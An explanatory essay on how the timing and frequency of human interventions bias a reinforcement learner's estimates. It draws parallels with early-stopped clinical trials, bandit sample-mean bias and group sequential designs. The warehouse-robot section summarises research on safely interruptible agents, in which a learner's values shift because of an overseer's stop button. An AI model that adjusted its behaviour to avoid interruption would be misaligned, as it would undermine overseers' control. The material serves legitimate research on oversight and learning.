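# How the frequency and timing of human intervention bias what an AI system learns

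## Interventions, estimates and bias

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a task through trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Some of its mistakes can be serious, so a person often watches and steps in. The program is the *learner* and the person is the *overseer*, although a second program can also be the overseer. An *intervention* is anything the overseer does to stop an attempt at the task, replace the learner's action or take over control, such as pressing a stop button, choosing a safer action or taking the wheel.

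Interventions keep robots from hitting walls, but they also change the data available to a robot that learns only from its own experience. If someone carries the robot indoors whenever it rains, it has no record of the reward it would have earned in the rain. A similar problem occurs in medical statistics, where a clinical trial that ends early because its results look good tends to overstate the treatment's benefit. How similar the two problems are depends on how the learner uses its estimates.

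### From rewards to a policy

At each step the learner observes its situation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new situation. The rule that picks the action is the *policy*. One attempt at the task from start to end is a *run* (an "episode" in the technical literature). A good policy collects as much reward as possible over the whole run, so the next reward alone is a poor guide to the best action. For example, the learner gets no reward for walking to the far shelf until it picks up the box.

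Many learners therefore keep *value estimates*. A value estimate, or Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total future reward the learner expects from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following its policy afterwards. Distant rewards usually count for slightly less than immediate ones, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, a reward of 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ is worth 0.86 at a distance of fifteen steps and 0.84 at seventeen. The simplest policy based on these estimates is the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest estimate. A greedy learner never corrects a wrong estimate for an action it has stopped taking, so designers usually make it act at random a small fraction of the time.

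The learner can get the estimates by plain averaging. It finishes a run, adds up the reward that followed each action, and moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards the total. This is slow because the learner can't update any estimate until the run ends. *Bootstrapping* is quicker because the learner can update after a single step. It updates the estimate for the situation it has just left, using the reward it received plus its current estimate for the situation it has reached.

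*Reinforcement Learning* works through a small example with a column of three squares and an exit at each end. Only the bottom exit gives a reward, which is 1. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each new estimate fully replaces the old one. On the first run, the learner eventually leaves the third square through the bottom exit, and the estimate for "down" on that square becomes 1. On the next run, the step from the second square to the third gives no reward, but it leads to a square with an estimate of 1, so the estimate for "down" on the second square becomes 0.9. One run later, the estimate for "down" on the first square becomes 0.81. The effect of the reward spreads back one square per run, and an error in an estimate would spread the same way.

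A learner that bootstraps needs some assumption about which action comes next. Sarsa, a standard *on-policy* method, uses the action that really does come next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new situation, $a'$ the next action, and $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves. Q-learning, the standard *off-policy* method, replaces $Q(s',a')$ with $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the highest estimate available in the new situation. On-policy learning estimates the value of the behaviour actually carried out, including its random experiments, while off-policy learning uses the same data to estimate the value of a different behaviour (for Q-learning, the best one). When an overseer intervenes, the behaviour carried out includes actions the overseer chose.

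### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong of Google DeepMind and Oxford, gives a small example of how this goes wrong. A robot can stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying earns more because it matters more to the owners. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to hurry out, shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns 0.

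Let $p$ be the probability that an outing ends in an intervention. Leaving discounting aside, the long-run average for going outside is

$$Q(\text{outside}) = (1-p)\times 1 + p \times 0 = 1-p,$$

while sorting stays at 0.6. A greedy robot goes out as long as $1-p$ is above 0.6, which means as long as $p$ is below 0.4. With rain on 30 percent of outings, going out is worth 0.7 and the robot carries boxes. With rain on half of them, as in the paper, it is worth 0.5 and the robot stays in and sorts. Nobody has touched the rewards for either job, and the boxes outside matter exactly as much as before. The interventions became more frequent, and that was enough to make the robot give up the more important job.

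(This arithmetic treats an outing as a single choice. The diagram in the paper has a separate, unpaid step for walking outside. Counted per step, an outing would average only 0.5 even in a country without rain, and sorting would win with no interventions at all. The example needs the per-outing reading.)

*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021), a review of statistical methods for trials, quotes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition of bias as "a systematic tendency" of an estimate to deviate from the true value. Numerically, *bias* is the difference between the average of an estimate over many repetitions and the true value. Bad luck alone is not bias. A robot that met rain on four of its first five outings has a poor estimate, but the average over many such robots may still be right.

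The bias therefore depends on which true value the robot's estimate is compared with. If the human keeps rescuing the robot from the rain indefinitely, going outside is worth 0.5, and the estimate is unbiased. For the task as the owners wrote it down, going outside is worth 1, and the bias is −0.5 (in general, $-p$). More experience does not shrink this bias, because it only brings the estimate closer to 0.5.

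Orseau and Armstrong agree with the owners. They assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function, and they think the learner is wrong to treat the interruptions as part of the task. Their view depends on the reward function being correct. If rain would have wrecked the robot, then 1 is the wrong answer, and the zeros contain real information about going out in the rain.

An off-policy learner is no safer in the example as described so far, because Q-learning averages in the zero reward for an outing like any other reward. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy starts by redefining an interruption so that the overseer leaves the rewards alone and forces the robot's next action, such as walking back in empty-handed. Q-learning then counts the zero against walking back in, and carrying a box keeps its value of 1. Sarsa still learns the lower value for going outside, because it values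 the forced action as part of its own behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong prove general versions of both results, under conditions on how often the interruptions occur.

### The comparison with clinical trials

Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee. The FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001), an early draft of the agency's rules on these committees, describes a group of experts who regularly review the accumulating data and advise the sponsor on participants' safety and on whether the trial still has scientific merit. Such committees go back to at least the early 1960s. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a law firm's summary of a newer FDA draft, lists the possible recommendations as continuing, modifying or stopping the trial.

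A *look*, or interim analysis, is a moment when the committee inspects the results and may act. A *stopping rule* specifies which results at a look lead to a stop. The *Early Stopping Bias* entry in Catalog of Bias, an online reference work on errors in health research, groups stops by reason. A trial that stops because the treatment seems to work is likely to overstate the benefit. One that stops because the treatment looks futile may understate the benefit, and one that stops for safety may overstate the harm, especially when few adverse events have occurred.

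Any interim result reflects both the treatment's effect and chance. If chance raises the result past the stopping threshold, the trial ends and the estimate remains inflated. The trial continues if chance lowers the result, and data from later patients then dilute the error.

An overseer who stops a learner's run because it is going badly biases the data, much as a committee does when it closes a trial because it is going well. In both cases the reason for stopping is connected with the results, so the data collected are no longer a fair sample of how things would have gone. Catalog of Bias holds that closing a trial for lack of money or slow recruitment is unlikely to introduce bias, since the reason has nothing to do with the findings. Roughly the same is true of a learner's run stopped for reasons unrelated to how it is going.

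The warehouse robot looks more like the trial that ran out of money, because rain doesn't change the reward its owners assign to carrying a box. But its estimates are still biased, because someone records a reward of zero when the task is interrupted. A trial that stops early doesn't have this problem, since nobody records the patients it never enrolled as deaths.

A bigger difference is that a learner acts on its estimate, and so changes what data it gets next, whereas a drug does not change in response to its own trial. Take the milder climate again, where it rains on 30 percent of outings and going outside is worth 0.7 even with every rescue counted against it. Suppose the robot tries two outings and from then on does whichever job has the higher average. The chance of at least one wet outing in two is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. One wet outing is enough to bring the average down to 0.5 or lower,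 and the robot then stays indoors for good, so its estimate never recovers. A robot with two dry outings starts from an estimate of 1 and keeps going out, which gives it the data that pull the estimate back towards 0.7. Overestimates therefore tend to be corrected here while underestimates persist, which is the reverse of what happens in a trial that stops for benefit. Occasional random actions would correct the underestimates, though slowly.

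Trial designers worry about a similar loop among the people involved. The FDA draft advises that in general only the committee should have access to interim data, because an investigator who knows of an early trend might recruit or monitor patients differently. Nobody can withhold interim data from a learner whose policy is to act on its latest estimates.

The comparison is closer for clinical trials that adapt as they go. *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, a guideline on the European Medicines Agency's site, covers trials whose plans allow for particular changes after an interim analysis. *Reinforcement Learning* lists clinical trials among the applications of contextual bandits, simple learning problems in which a choice earns a reward but does not affect the next situation. In a trial, the situation is the patient's features and the action is the treatment the doctor picks.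 When a trial adapts, early results can affect which data are collected later. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, the usual estimates are prone to bias in many adaptive designs because they take no account of the adaptations. A robot's situation still differs from a trial's, because its action determines where it is a moment later, while one patient's treatment does not determine which patient comes next.

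### Trigger, timing and record

The warehouse example combines three things that can vary separately: what triggers the intervention, how often and when it happens, and how the learner records the interrupted run.

The trigger for an intervention may be a clock, the weather, the learner's own poor performance, or something the overseer notices but the learner cannot. What the learner can see makes a large difference. In the paper's diagram, the robot finds out about the rain only once it is outside. If it could see the sky beforehand, it could keep separate estimates for wet and dry days, then go out when it is dry and sort boxes when it is wet. If it rains half the time, that earns 0.8 a day on average, compared with 0.6 for never leaving. The hard cases are *informative interventions*, whose timing depends on something that also predicts the outcome and that the learner does not see.

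Frequency has a threshold effect on behaviour. Below $p = 0.4$, the warehouse robot's estimate is off by $p$ but its behaviour is fine; a little above it, the robot never goes out. The usual measure of frequency is the *intervention rate*, the share of steps on which the overseer intervenes. This measure can make interventions look rare. If the overseer stops every hundred-step run once, the rate is 1 percent by steps but 100 percent by runs. Timing also matters because a stop just before the payoff removes more reward than one just after it, and a stop in the first few runs affects estimates based on little other data. A learner ought to take some interruptions into account. Orseau and Armstrong mention a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, where one would want the robot to finish up or put things down safely beforehand, but they leave that case open.

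Programs commonly record the last step of a run with a flag, "done", which sets all future reward to zero. This is correct when the learner has gone through an exit. In the three-square example, the estimates for "down" after the third run are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If an overseer then lifts the learner out just as it steps from the second square to the third, and the program raises the flag, the second square's estimate drops from 0.9 to 0. On the next run, the first square's estimate also drops to 0. If the program instead treats the third square as a place where the run would have continued, the update is $0.9 \times 1$ and the estimates don't change.

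Discarding interrupted runs is also likely to introduce a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote. Suppose a dry outing earns 1, and an outing in the rain would earn 0.4, because wet boxes slip, if the human did not interrupt it. If it rains half the time, going outside is worth 0.7 on average. A robot that scores its interrupted outings as zero estimates 0.5, and one that deletes them estimates 1.

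## Mathematical results on averages that stop when someone decides

The warehouse robot's estimates were wrong because of how it scored interrupted outings, or because it discarded them. An average can be biased even when every entry is accurate and none is missing, if the number of entries depends on their values.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for this error. They work with *multi-armed bandits*, problems named after slot machines. The learner has several options ("arms"), each with a fixed but unknown average reward, and at every step it tries one of them. Take a single option. Let $\mu$ be its true mean reward, $N$ the number of times the learner has tried it when everything stops, and $\hat\mu$ the plain average of those $N$ rewards. The bias of that average is

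$$E[\hat\mu]-\mu \;=\; -\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu,\,N)}{E[N]}.$$

If high averages tend to come with many tries, the covariance is positive and the average is too low overall, and if they tend to come with few, the covariance is negative and the average is too high. If someone fixed the number of tries in advance, or a power cut ended them, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

### Deriving the identity

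The derivation starts from Wald's identity, a standard result about random sums. Write $S$ for the total reward from the option. Then

$$E[S] = \mu\,E[N].$$

To see why, suppose someone is deciding whether to make a tenth try. They have seen the first nine rewards but not the tenth. If the try goes ahead, its reward is $\mu$ on average, however the first nine turned out. The same holds for every other try, so each one that takes place adds $\mu$ to the expected total, provided the expected number of tries is finite. Under the same condition, a gambler making fair bets at fixed stakes can't profit on average by choosing when to stop.

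The total is the average times the number of tries, $S=\hat\mu N$, so Wald's identity can be rearranged to $\mu = E[\hat\mu N]/E[N]$. Subtracting this from the expected average gives

$$E[\hat\mu]-\mu \;=\; \frac{E[\hat\mu]\,E[N]-E[\hat\mu N]}{E[N]},$$

and the top line is the covariance with its sign reversed. The expected total is always right for the number of tries made. The trouble comes from dividing by $N$, because a record of one try then counts for as much as a record of fifty.

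Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that stops at the first success. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5. Half of all records then consist of one success, with an average of 1. A quarter have one failure and one success, with an average of 1/2, an eighth have an average of 1/3, and so on. The expected estimate is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac13+\dots=\ln 2\approx 0.693.$$

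The identity gives the same answer. Every record contains exactly one success, so $\hat\mu N$ is always 1, while $N$ averages 2. The covariance is $1-2\times0.693=-0.386$, and the bias is $0.386/2=0.193$. For a general success rate $\mu$, the expected estimate is $\mu\ln(1/\mu)/(1-\mu)$, so the relative bias is larger when successes are rarer. A true rate of 0.1 gives an expected estimate of 0.256.

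An overseer is more likely to stop a run at the first failure, in which case the same formula applies with success and failure swapped. If a learner gets 90 percent of its steps right and someone ends each run at the first mistake, the average share of correct steps per run is 74.4 percent. Longer runs have a higher share of correct steps, so the covariance between run length and that share is positive, and the average makes the learner look considerably worse than it is.

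### Stopping, sampling and choosing

Results in a bandit experiment can affect when it stops, how often the learner samples each option along the way, and which option someone picks to report at the end. Shin and colleagues define an "optimistic" version of each effect. Their definitions use a table, filled in beforehand, of every reward each option would ever return, and consider what happens when one entry is raised and the others stay the same. Under optimistic stopping, the change can only make the experiment stop earlier. Under optimistic sampling, it can only increase the number of times the learner has tried that entry's option by any given moment. Under optimistic choosing, it can only make that option more likely to be reported.

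They prove that optimistic stopping and optimistic choosing each bias the average upward or not at all, while optimistic sampling biases it downward or not at all. Each result assumes that the other two decisions don't depend on the rewards. The reward distributions can have any shape with a finite mean, provided the number of tries meets some mild conditions.

The upward bias from stopping is the same one seen in trials that end early for benefit. Sampling biases averages downward, because an option that starts with good luck gets tried again and its average tends to fall back toward the true mean, while an option that starts with bad luck is tried less often and its average tends to stay too low. This happened to the warehouse robot that stayed indoors after a wet start. In the simulations, three standard learning rules each made 200 choices among three options with true means of 1, 2 and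 3, and this was repeated 10,000 times. The averages for all three options were too low under every rule, including the greedy one.

More data would fix this only if the learner actually collects it. In a companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show that the average converges to the truth when the number of tries is certain to grow without limit. Growth in the *expected* number is not enough. Their counterexample is a learner that tries an option once, abandons it for good if the result is extreme, and otherwise sticks with it for good. If "extreme" means more than 1.96 standard deviations from the true mean, the expected number of tries goes to infinity, but 5 percent of learners stay at least that far from the truth however long the experiment runs.

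The covariance identity is about an option named in advance, so choosing an option by its results needs a separate argument. Suppose the learner draws once from each of two options whose rewards both follow a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of zero. Each draw is an unbiased estimate of its option's mean, but the larger of the two averages 0.56. With $K$ options, the average of the largest draw grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln K}$.

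When all three decisions depend on the rewards, the biases can partly cancel, so it isn't obvious whether the overall bias is upward or downward. Shin and colleagues answer this for one algorithm, lil'UCB, which searches for the best option and stops once it has tried one option far more than the rest. They show that the winning option's average is biased upward whatever the reward distributions. Someone who deploys that option should therefore expect a lower reward than the recorded average.

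An overseer who stops on bad results is the reverse of the optimistic case. A better reward can only postpone the stop, so high averages go with long records, the covariance is positive and the average is too low. In one of the simulations, the experiment alternated between two options and stopped once the first was far enough ahead of the second, or after 200 draws. Poor results from the second option brought the stop closer, and its average was too low both when the options were equally good and when the first was better. The bias was larger when the first was better because the experiment stopped sooner.

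The calculation for a given option is the same whether an overseer ends the run or the learner stops choosing that option. Both cut the record short after bad luck. If a learner already avoids options that have gone badly, and an overseer also stops it when things go badly, the two effects bias the average in the same direction, provided a better reward never makes the stop come earlier.

The size of the bias depends heavily on how early the experiment can stop. Shin and colleagues quote a classical result for a total that drifts upwards continuously with random noise of variance 1 per unit of time. If the experiment stops when the total first reaches a level $b$, the average has an upward bias of exactly $1/b$, whatever the drift. The bias is therefore 0.5 for a level of 2 and 0.1 for a level of 10.

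### Three tosses of a coin

A smaller example separates the timing of a stop from its frequency. A run is at most three tosses of a fair coin, with heads as success. An overseer looks at the tosses so far and ends the run if fewer than half are successes.

Suppose first that the only look comes after toss 2. The overseer stops the run if both tosses failed, which happens a quarter of the time, and the run's average is then 0. Another quarter of runs start with two successes and end with an average of 1 or 2/3, so 5/6 in the mean. The remaining half have one success and one failure, and the third toss takes them to 2/3 or 1/3, so 1/2 in the mean. The expected estimate is

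$$\tfrac14\cdot0+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{11}{24}\approx0.458.$$

Adding a look after toss 1 lowers the expected estimate to 1/3. Half of all runs start with a failure and stop there, with an average of 0. The other half start with a success, so their average can't be below one half after toss 2. They always reach toss 3, where their mean is 2/3.

| Looks | Runs stopped | Expected tosses per run | Expected successes per run | Expected average of a run | All successes over all tosses |
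|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After toss 2 | 25% | 2.75 | 1.375 | 0.458 | 0.5 |
| After tosses 1 and 2 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Adding the early look makes the bias four times as large, moving it from −0.042 to −0.167. The second look then has no effect, because every run that passes the first also passes the second. An overseer who looked only after toss 1 would produce the same bias.

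The early look also doubles the share of runs stopped, but its timing explains the lower estimate. An overseer who looks only after toss 2 and stops whenever that toss is a failure also stops half of the runs, yet the expected estimate is still 0.458, compared with 0.333 when the stop comes after toss 1. The extra stops don't change the estimate because they fall on runs with one success in two tosses, and those runs average one half whether they stop or continue.

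The last column of the table follows from Wald's identity. If the learner divides the total number of successes by the total number of tosses across all runs, a stopped run carries less weight because it has fewer tosses. Over many runs, this ratio approaches 0.5 under every schedule. With looks after tosses 1 and 2, its expected value is 0.417 after two runs and 0.487 after ten. A learner that averages the runs' averages instead settles at 0.333.

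So the same overseer, stopping the same runs at the same moments, biases a learner permanently or hardly at all, depending on whether the learner averages by run or by step.

Averaging by step works here because every toss has the same chance of success. In many tasks the reward comes late, as when moving a box brings no reward until the box reaches the shelf. Stopped runs then contribute early steps, which have no reward, and few of the later steps that do, so the average over all steps is too low.

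Many learners average the total reward of a run. By Wald's identity, the expected total is 0.5 times the expected number of tosses, so it is 1.5 without looks, 1.375 with the late look and 1 with the early one. This shortfall is a different kind of error from bias in the average per toss. If the overseer ended half the runs after toss 1 by drawing lots, the expected total would still fall to 1, but the average per toss would be unbiased.

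### Whether the stopping rule matters at all

Some statisticians hold that none of this should affect what anyone concludes from a given set of data. In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) call this position the Stopping Rule Principle, under which the reason for stopping an experiment is irrelevant to the evidence it provides. They trace it to George Barnard, who in the late 1940s was reluctant to let an experimenter's intentions affect the conclusions.

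The argument turns on the *likelihood*, meaning the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown quantity. Take a coin with unknown success rate $\theta$ and a record of $s$ successes in $n$ tosses. The probability of getting that record, including the fact that it ended when it did, is

$$\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\;\times\;\prod_{\text{looks}} P(\text{decision at this look}\mid\text{tosses so far}).$$

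The second factor covers the overseer's decisions, which depend on the recorded tosses and not on $\theta$ itself. The factor is therefore the same for every value of $\theta$ and cancels when we compare those values. A single failure followed by a stop gives the same evidence about the coin whether the overseer stopped because of the failure or had planned to toss only once.

A Bayesian statistician starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs before seeing the data, and uses the likelihood to update it to a *posterior*, which expresses beliefs afterwards. If the stopping rule cancels from the likelihood, it cannot affect the posterior. In a 1963 paper for psychologists, Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation".

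Berger and Wolpert find it odd that a result's significance can depend on what a scientist would have done had the data been different. In their example, a scientist brings a statistician 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.2. The average is two standard errors from zero, which is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if it hadn't been significant, and the scientist replies, "Taken another hundred." With two chances to reach significance, the threshold rises to 2.18 standard errors at each, so the result is no longer significant, even though the second hundred observations were never taken.

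*Frequentists* think the question was fair, because they judge a method by how often it errs over many repetitions, and a method with more chances to find something errs more often. Sanborn and Hills (2013), in *Frequentist implications of optional stopping on Bayesian hypothesis tests*, tabulate the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis (the hypothesis of no effect) when a researcher tests repeatedly at the 5 percent level. It is 8 percent with two tests, 14 percent with five and 32 percent with fifty, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of tests grows. A frequentist blog post, *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), argues that the actual significance level is the probability of a nominally significant result at any of the stopping points. Frequentists do stop early, but they adjust their significance thresholds to account for it.

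Berger and Wolpert agree that a guaranteed long-run error rate is appealing, but they doubt it is the rate people want. Their example is a test that rejects 1 percent of true null hypotheses and also detects only 1 percent of real effects. If true nulls and real effects are equally common, half of the test's rejections are mistakes.

Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, tested the Bayesian claim by simulation. He generated data either from no effect or from an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, with equal probability, and computed the posterior odds between the two. He first ran 20,000 experiments of each kind, with ten observations per experiment. Among those with odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, 3,072 came from the no-effect group and 858 from the other, a ratio of 3.6. He then ran each experiment until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. The odds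 clustered at the stopping thresholds, but they still matched the true ratios of no-effect to effect experiments.

Another simulation in the same article measured the frequentist false-positive rate. When sampling continued until the result was significant at the 5 percent level or until there were 25 observations, about 11.5 percent of the experiments with no true effect gave a significant result.

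Both sets of figures are correct, and the coin example shows why they are consistent. A Bayesian who starts out finding every success rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible estimates $(s+1)/(n+2)$, so a run stopped after one failure gives 1/3. In a large collection of coins whose true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those that fail on the first toss have an average true rate of 1/3, whatever rule ended the run. For fair coins alone, with looks after tosses 1 and 2, the Bayesian's estimate averages 0.467 over many runs, compared with 0.5 when every run goes to three tosses. Early stopping therefore biases the estimate for fair coins, and the errors cancel only when averaged across the whole collection.

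Bias, as used so far, compares the average estimate over many repetitions with one true value, so it is a frequentist idea. It is the natural measure for a developer who trains many copies of a learner on the same task. The Bayesian guarantee applies across a range of tasks, and it holds if the prior describes that range.

### When optional stopping harms Bayesians

In practice, most Bayesians use default priors, which are chosen for mathematical convenience and not because anyone believes them, as de Heide and Grünwald (2017) point out in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. A common default prior for a coin's success rate makes a value within 0.01 of either 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as a value within 0.01 of a half. Anyone who believed that should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs a dollar in the second. De Heide and Grünwald asked several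 Bayesians who use this prior, and most declined.

Their main experiment modifies Rouder's and concerns a fertiliser that may change the height of wheat from a known mean of 1 metre. As long as they drew the true effects from the default prior, the posterior odds stayed accurate under optional stopping, as Rouder had found. But that prior has heavy tails. In a similar example with corn, it implies a chance of more than one in twenty that a fertiliser adds 6 metres or more. So they repeated the experiment with the new mean fixed at a more plausible 1.3 metres. With ten observations, the odds were slightly off. When sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25, the odds were badly off, and experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence on average. Other plausible means gave similar results.

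Some default priors cause a more basic problem because they depend on the design of the experiment. One popular prior for regression changes with the number of plants and their doses. If the researcher planned 40 pots but stops at 23, it is unclear whether to use the prior for 40 or the prior for 23, and the choice affects the result.

De Heide and Grünwald identify a class of default priors that stay accurate for any true value, but these exist only for certain background quantities, such as the unknown spread of the measurements, and never for the effect under study. Bayesians and frequentists also agree in one case. If the null hypothesis is a single value and the prior odds are even, a Bayesian who rejects it only when the odds against it exceed 20 to 1 will wrongly reject it at most 5 percent of the time, under any stopping rule.

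De Heide and Grünwald grant that someone who truly believes the prior can ignore the stopping rule, but they argue that optional stopping still makes the conclusions more sensitive to the prior than a fixed sample size would. Their view seems right for learning systems, whose starting estimates are usually chosen for convenience. The learner in the three-square example started with an estimate of zero for every move, though nobody believed that every move was worthless.

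### Stops that depend on something hidden

The Bayesian argument requires that the decision to stop depend only on data the analyst also has, or on pure chance such as drawing lots. The overseer's decisions cancelled from the likelihood because they depended only on the tosses in the record.

Suppose the overseer sees each toss before the learner does, and ends the run just before a failure can enter the record. The learner's record then contains only successes, so averaging by run or by step gives 1, although the coin is fair. Wald's identity no longer applies, because whether a toss enters the record now depends on the toss itself. A Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule becomes steadily more certain that the coin never fails. A run that ends this way after $s$ successes has probability $\theta^{s}(1-\theta)$. The factor $1-\theta$ comes from the stop and does not cancel, and a Bayesian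 who knew the overseer's rule could use it to get the right answer.

Shin and colleagues impose a related condition in the frequentist setting, requiring that the decision to stop use only what has happened so far, plus independent randomness. They treat "rewinding", in which an analyst uses later data to pick an earlier moment, as a separate source of bias. An overseer who trims a log to end just before things went wrong is doing the same.

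An overseer with better information than the learner routinely violates the condition. For example, a safety driver may brake for a cyclist that the car's cameras missed. The car's record of that trip then shows an ordinary street and no collision. Unless someone also records why the driver braked, neither a different average nor a better prior will recover what would have happened if the driver had not braked.

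## How clinical trials plan their interim looks

A trial committee has an easier job than the safety driver who brakes for a cyclist the car's cameras missed. It decides mostly from results already in the record, and the trial's designers can write down the stopping rule before the first patient enrols. They need a rule because repeated testing produces false positives: 14 percent of the time, in Sanborn and Hills's table, for five tests at the 5 percent level. (The figure is below 25 percent because each look reuses the data from the looks before it, so the same fluke tends to show up at several of them.)

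A *group sequential design* brings the rate back to 5 percent by setting a schedule of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at some or all of them.

### Setting the thresholds

The thresholds apply to the observed effect divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. A single test at the 5 percent level requires a ratio of at least 1.96.

The simplest plan, named after the statistician Stuart Pocock, uses the same higher threshold at every look. With five equally spaced looks, the threshold is 2.41, which means testing at the 1.6 percent level each time.

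The O'Brien–Fleming plan instead holds the threshold constant for the running total of the evidence. After a fifth of the data, the total must be as far from zero as it would have to be at the end. Chance moves the total much less early on, so the same distance is more standard errors at an early look than at a late one. With five looks, the threshold at look $k$ is $2.04\sqrt{5/k}$ standard errors, which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last.

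| Share of data collected | No plan | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | O'Brien–Fleming-type spending | Error spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 4.88 | 0.0001% |
| 40% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.36 | 0.08% |
| 60% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.68 | 0.76% |
| 80% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.4% |
| 100% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 | 5% |
| False positives overall | 14% | 5% | 5% | 5% | |

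Pocock's plan makes it easier to stop early but requires a stronger result at the end. A trial that finishes with a ratio of 2.2 fails under this plan, though it would have succeeded with no interim looks. To keep an 80 percent chance of detecting a given effect, investigators using Pocock's plan with five looks have to plan for about 23 percent more patients than they would without looks. With the O'Brien–Fleming plan, they need about 3 percent more.

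Both plans assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, but real committees don't keep to such a schedule. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the American edition of the draft international guideline, mentions that committees meet on calendar dates, so the sample size at a look can differ from the plan.

Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 with the *error-spending function*. It treats the permitted 5 percent as a budget and states how much of it the trial may have used by the time a share $t$ of the planned data is in. Kluge and Brannath (2026), in *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals in graphical group sequential test procedures*, give the two standard versions. For a total budget $\gamma$, the one that imitates Pocock is

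$$a(t)=\gamma\,\ln\big(1+(e-1)\,t\big),$$

and the one that imitates O'Brien–Fleming is

$$a(t)=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma/2)}{\sqrt t}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both start at 0 and reach $\gamma$ at $t=1$. A test that allows for benefit and harm spends 2.5 percent in each direction.

At the first look, the statisticians work out $t$, read off $a(t)$, and set the threshold so that a useless treatment would cross it with probability $a(t)$. At the second look, they set a new threshold so that the probability of a useless treatment crossing it, without having crossed the first, equals the increase in $a$ since the first look. Later looks work the same way.

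Suppose a committee planned its first look for the halfway point. The O'Brien–Fleming-type function would then have released 0.3 percentage points of the 5 percent budget, and the trial would need a p-value below 0.003 to stop. If the meeting slips until 60 percent of the data is in, the function will have released 0.76 percentage points, and the required p-value becomes 0.008. The committee doesn't have to decide in advance how many looks there will be. But $t$ is a share of a planned total, so that total has to be known, and the guarantee fails if the committee uses the results to choose its meeting dates.

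### Bias that the thresholds leave in place

All of these plans control how often a useless treatment passes, but they don't correct the estimate of how well a useful one works.

A trial large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the true effect with a single test at the end might add one O'Brien–Fleming look at the halfway point, where the threshold is 2.80. About 21 percent of such trials stop there for benefit, and they overstate the effect by 70 percent on average, which is the *conditional bias* of trials stopping at that look. The other trials run to the end and understate the effect by 9 percent on average. Over all the trials, the average estimate is 7 percent too high, which is the *unconditional bias*.

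With Pocock's threshold for two looks, 2.18, about 42 percent of the trials stop halfway. The trials that stop overstate the effect by 47 percent on average, and the average overstatement across all trials is 10 percent. The stricter threshold therefore reduces the overall bias but increases the bias in the trials that stop, because a trial needs a larger chance overestimate to cross it.

Statisticians from drug companies and European regulators describe the same pattern in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues, 2026). They call the unconditional bias relatively small and the conditional bias after an early stop potentially substantial. They also cite a defence of early stopping by Freidlin and Korn, who found that the conditional bias is usually not much larger than the overestimate in comparable positive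 trials of fixed length. Freidlin and Korn conclude that under a well-designed plan, stopping once at least half the data have been collected has a negligible effect on estimation.

The two-look example partly supports them. If nobody had looked early, the luckiest 21 percent of full-length trials would still have overstated the effect by 49 percent. Most of the 70 percent overstatement therefore comes from singling out lucky trials, and the rest from having half as much data. This is a fair defence of stopping rules, but a doctor who reads about one stopped trial still sees an estimate that is probably much too high.

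### Correcting the estimate afterwards

The three-toss coin game is small enough that its bias can be corrected exactly. With a single look after toss 2, the success rate per run averaged 0.458 instead of 0.5.

The first two tosses always take place, so their average is unbiased, but it ignores the third. To use the third toss as well, we can average the first-two-toss estimate over all the sequences that could have produced the final record. A record of one success in three tosses must have started with one success and one failure, because a run that started with two failures would have stopped. In either order, the first two tosses average 1/2, so the corrected estimate for this record is 1/2 rather than the plain average of 1/3. The other possible records keep their plain averages, and the expected estimate is now exactly 0.5.

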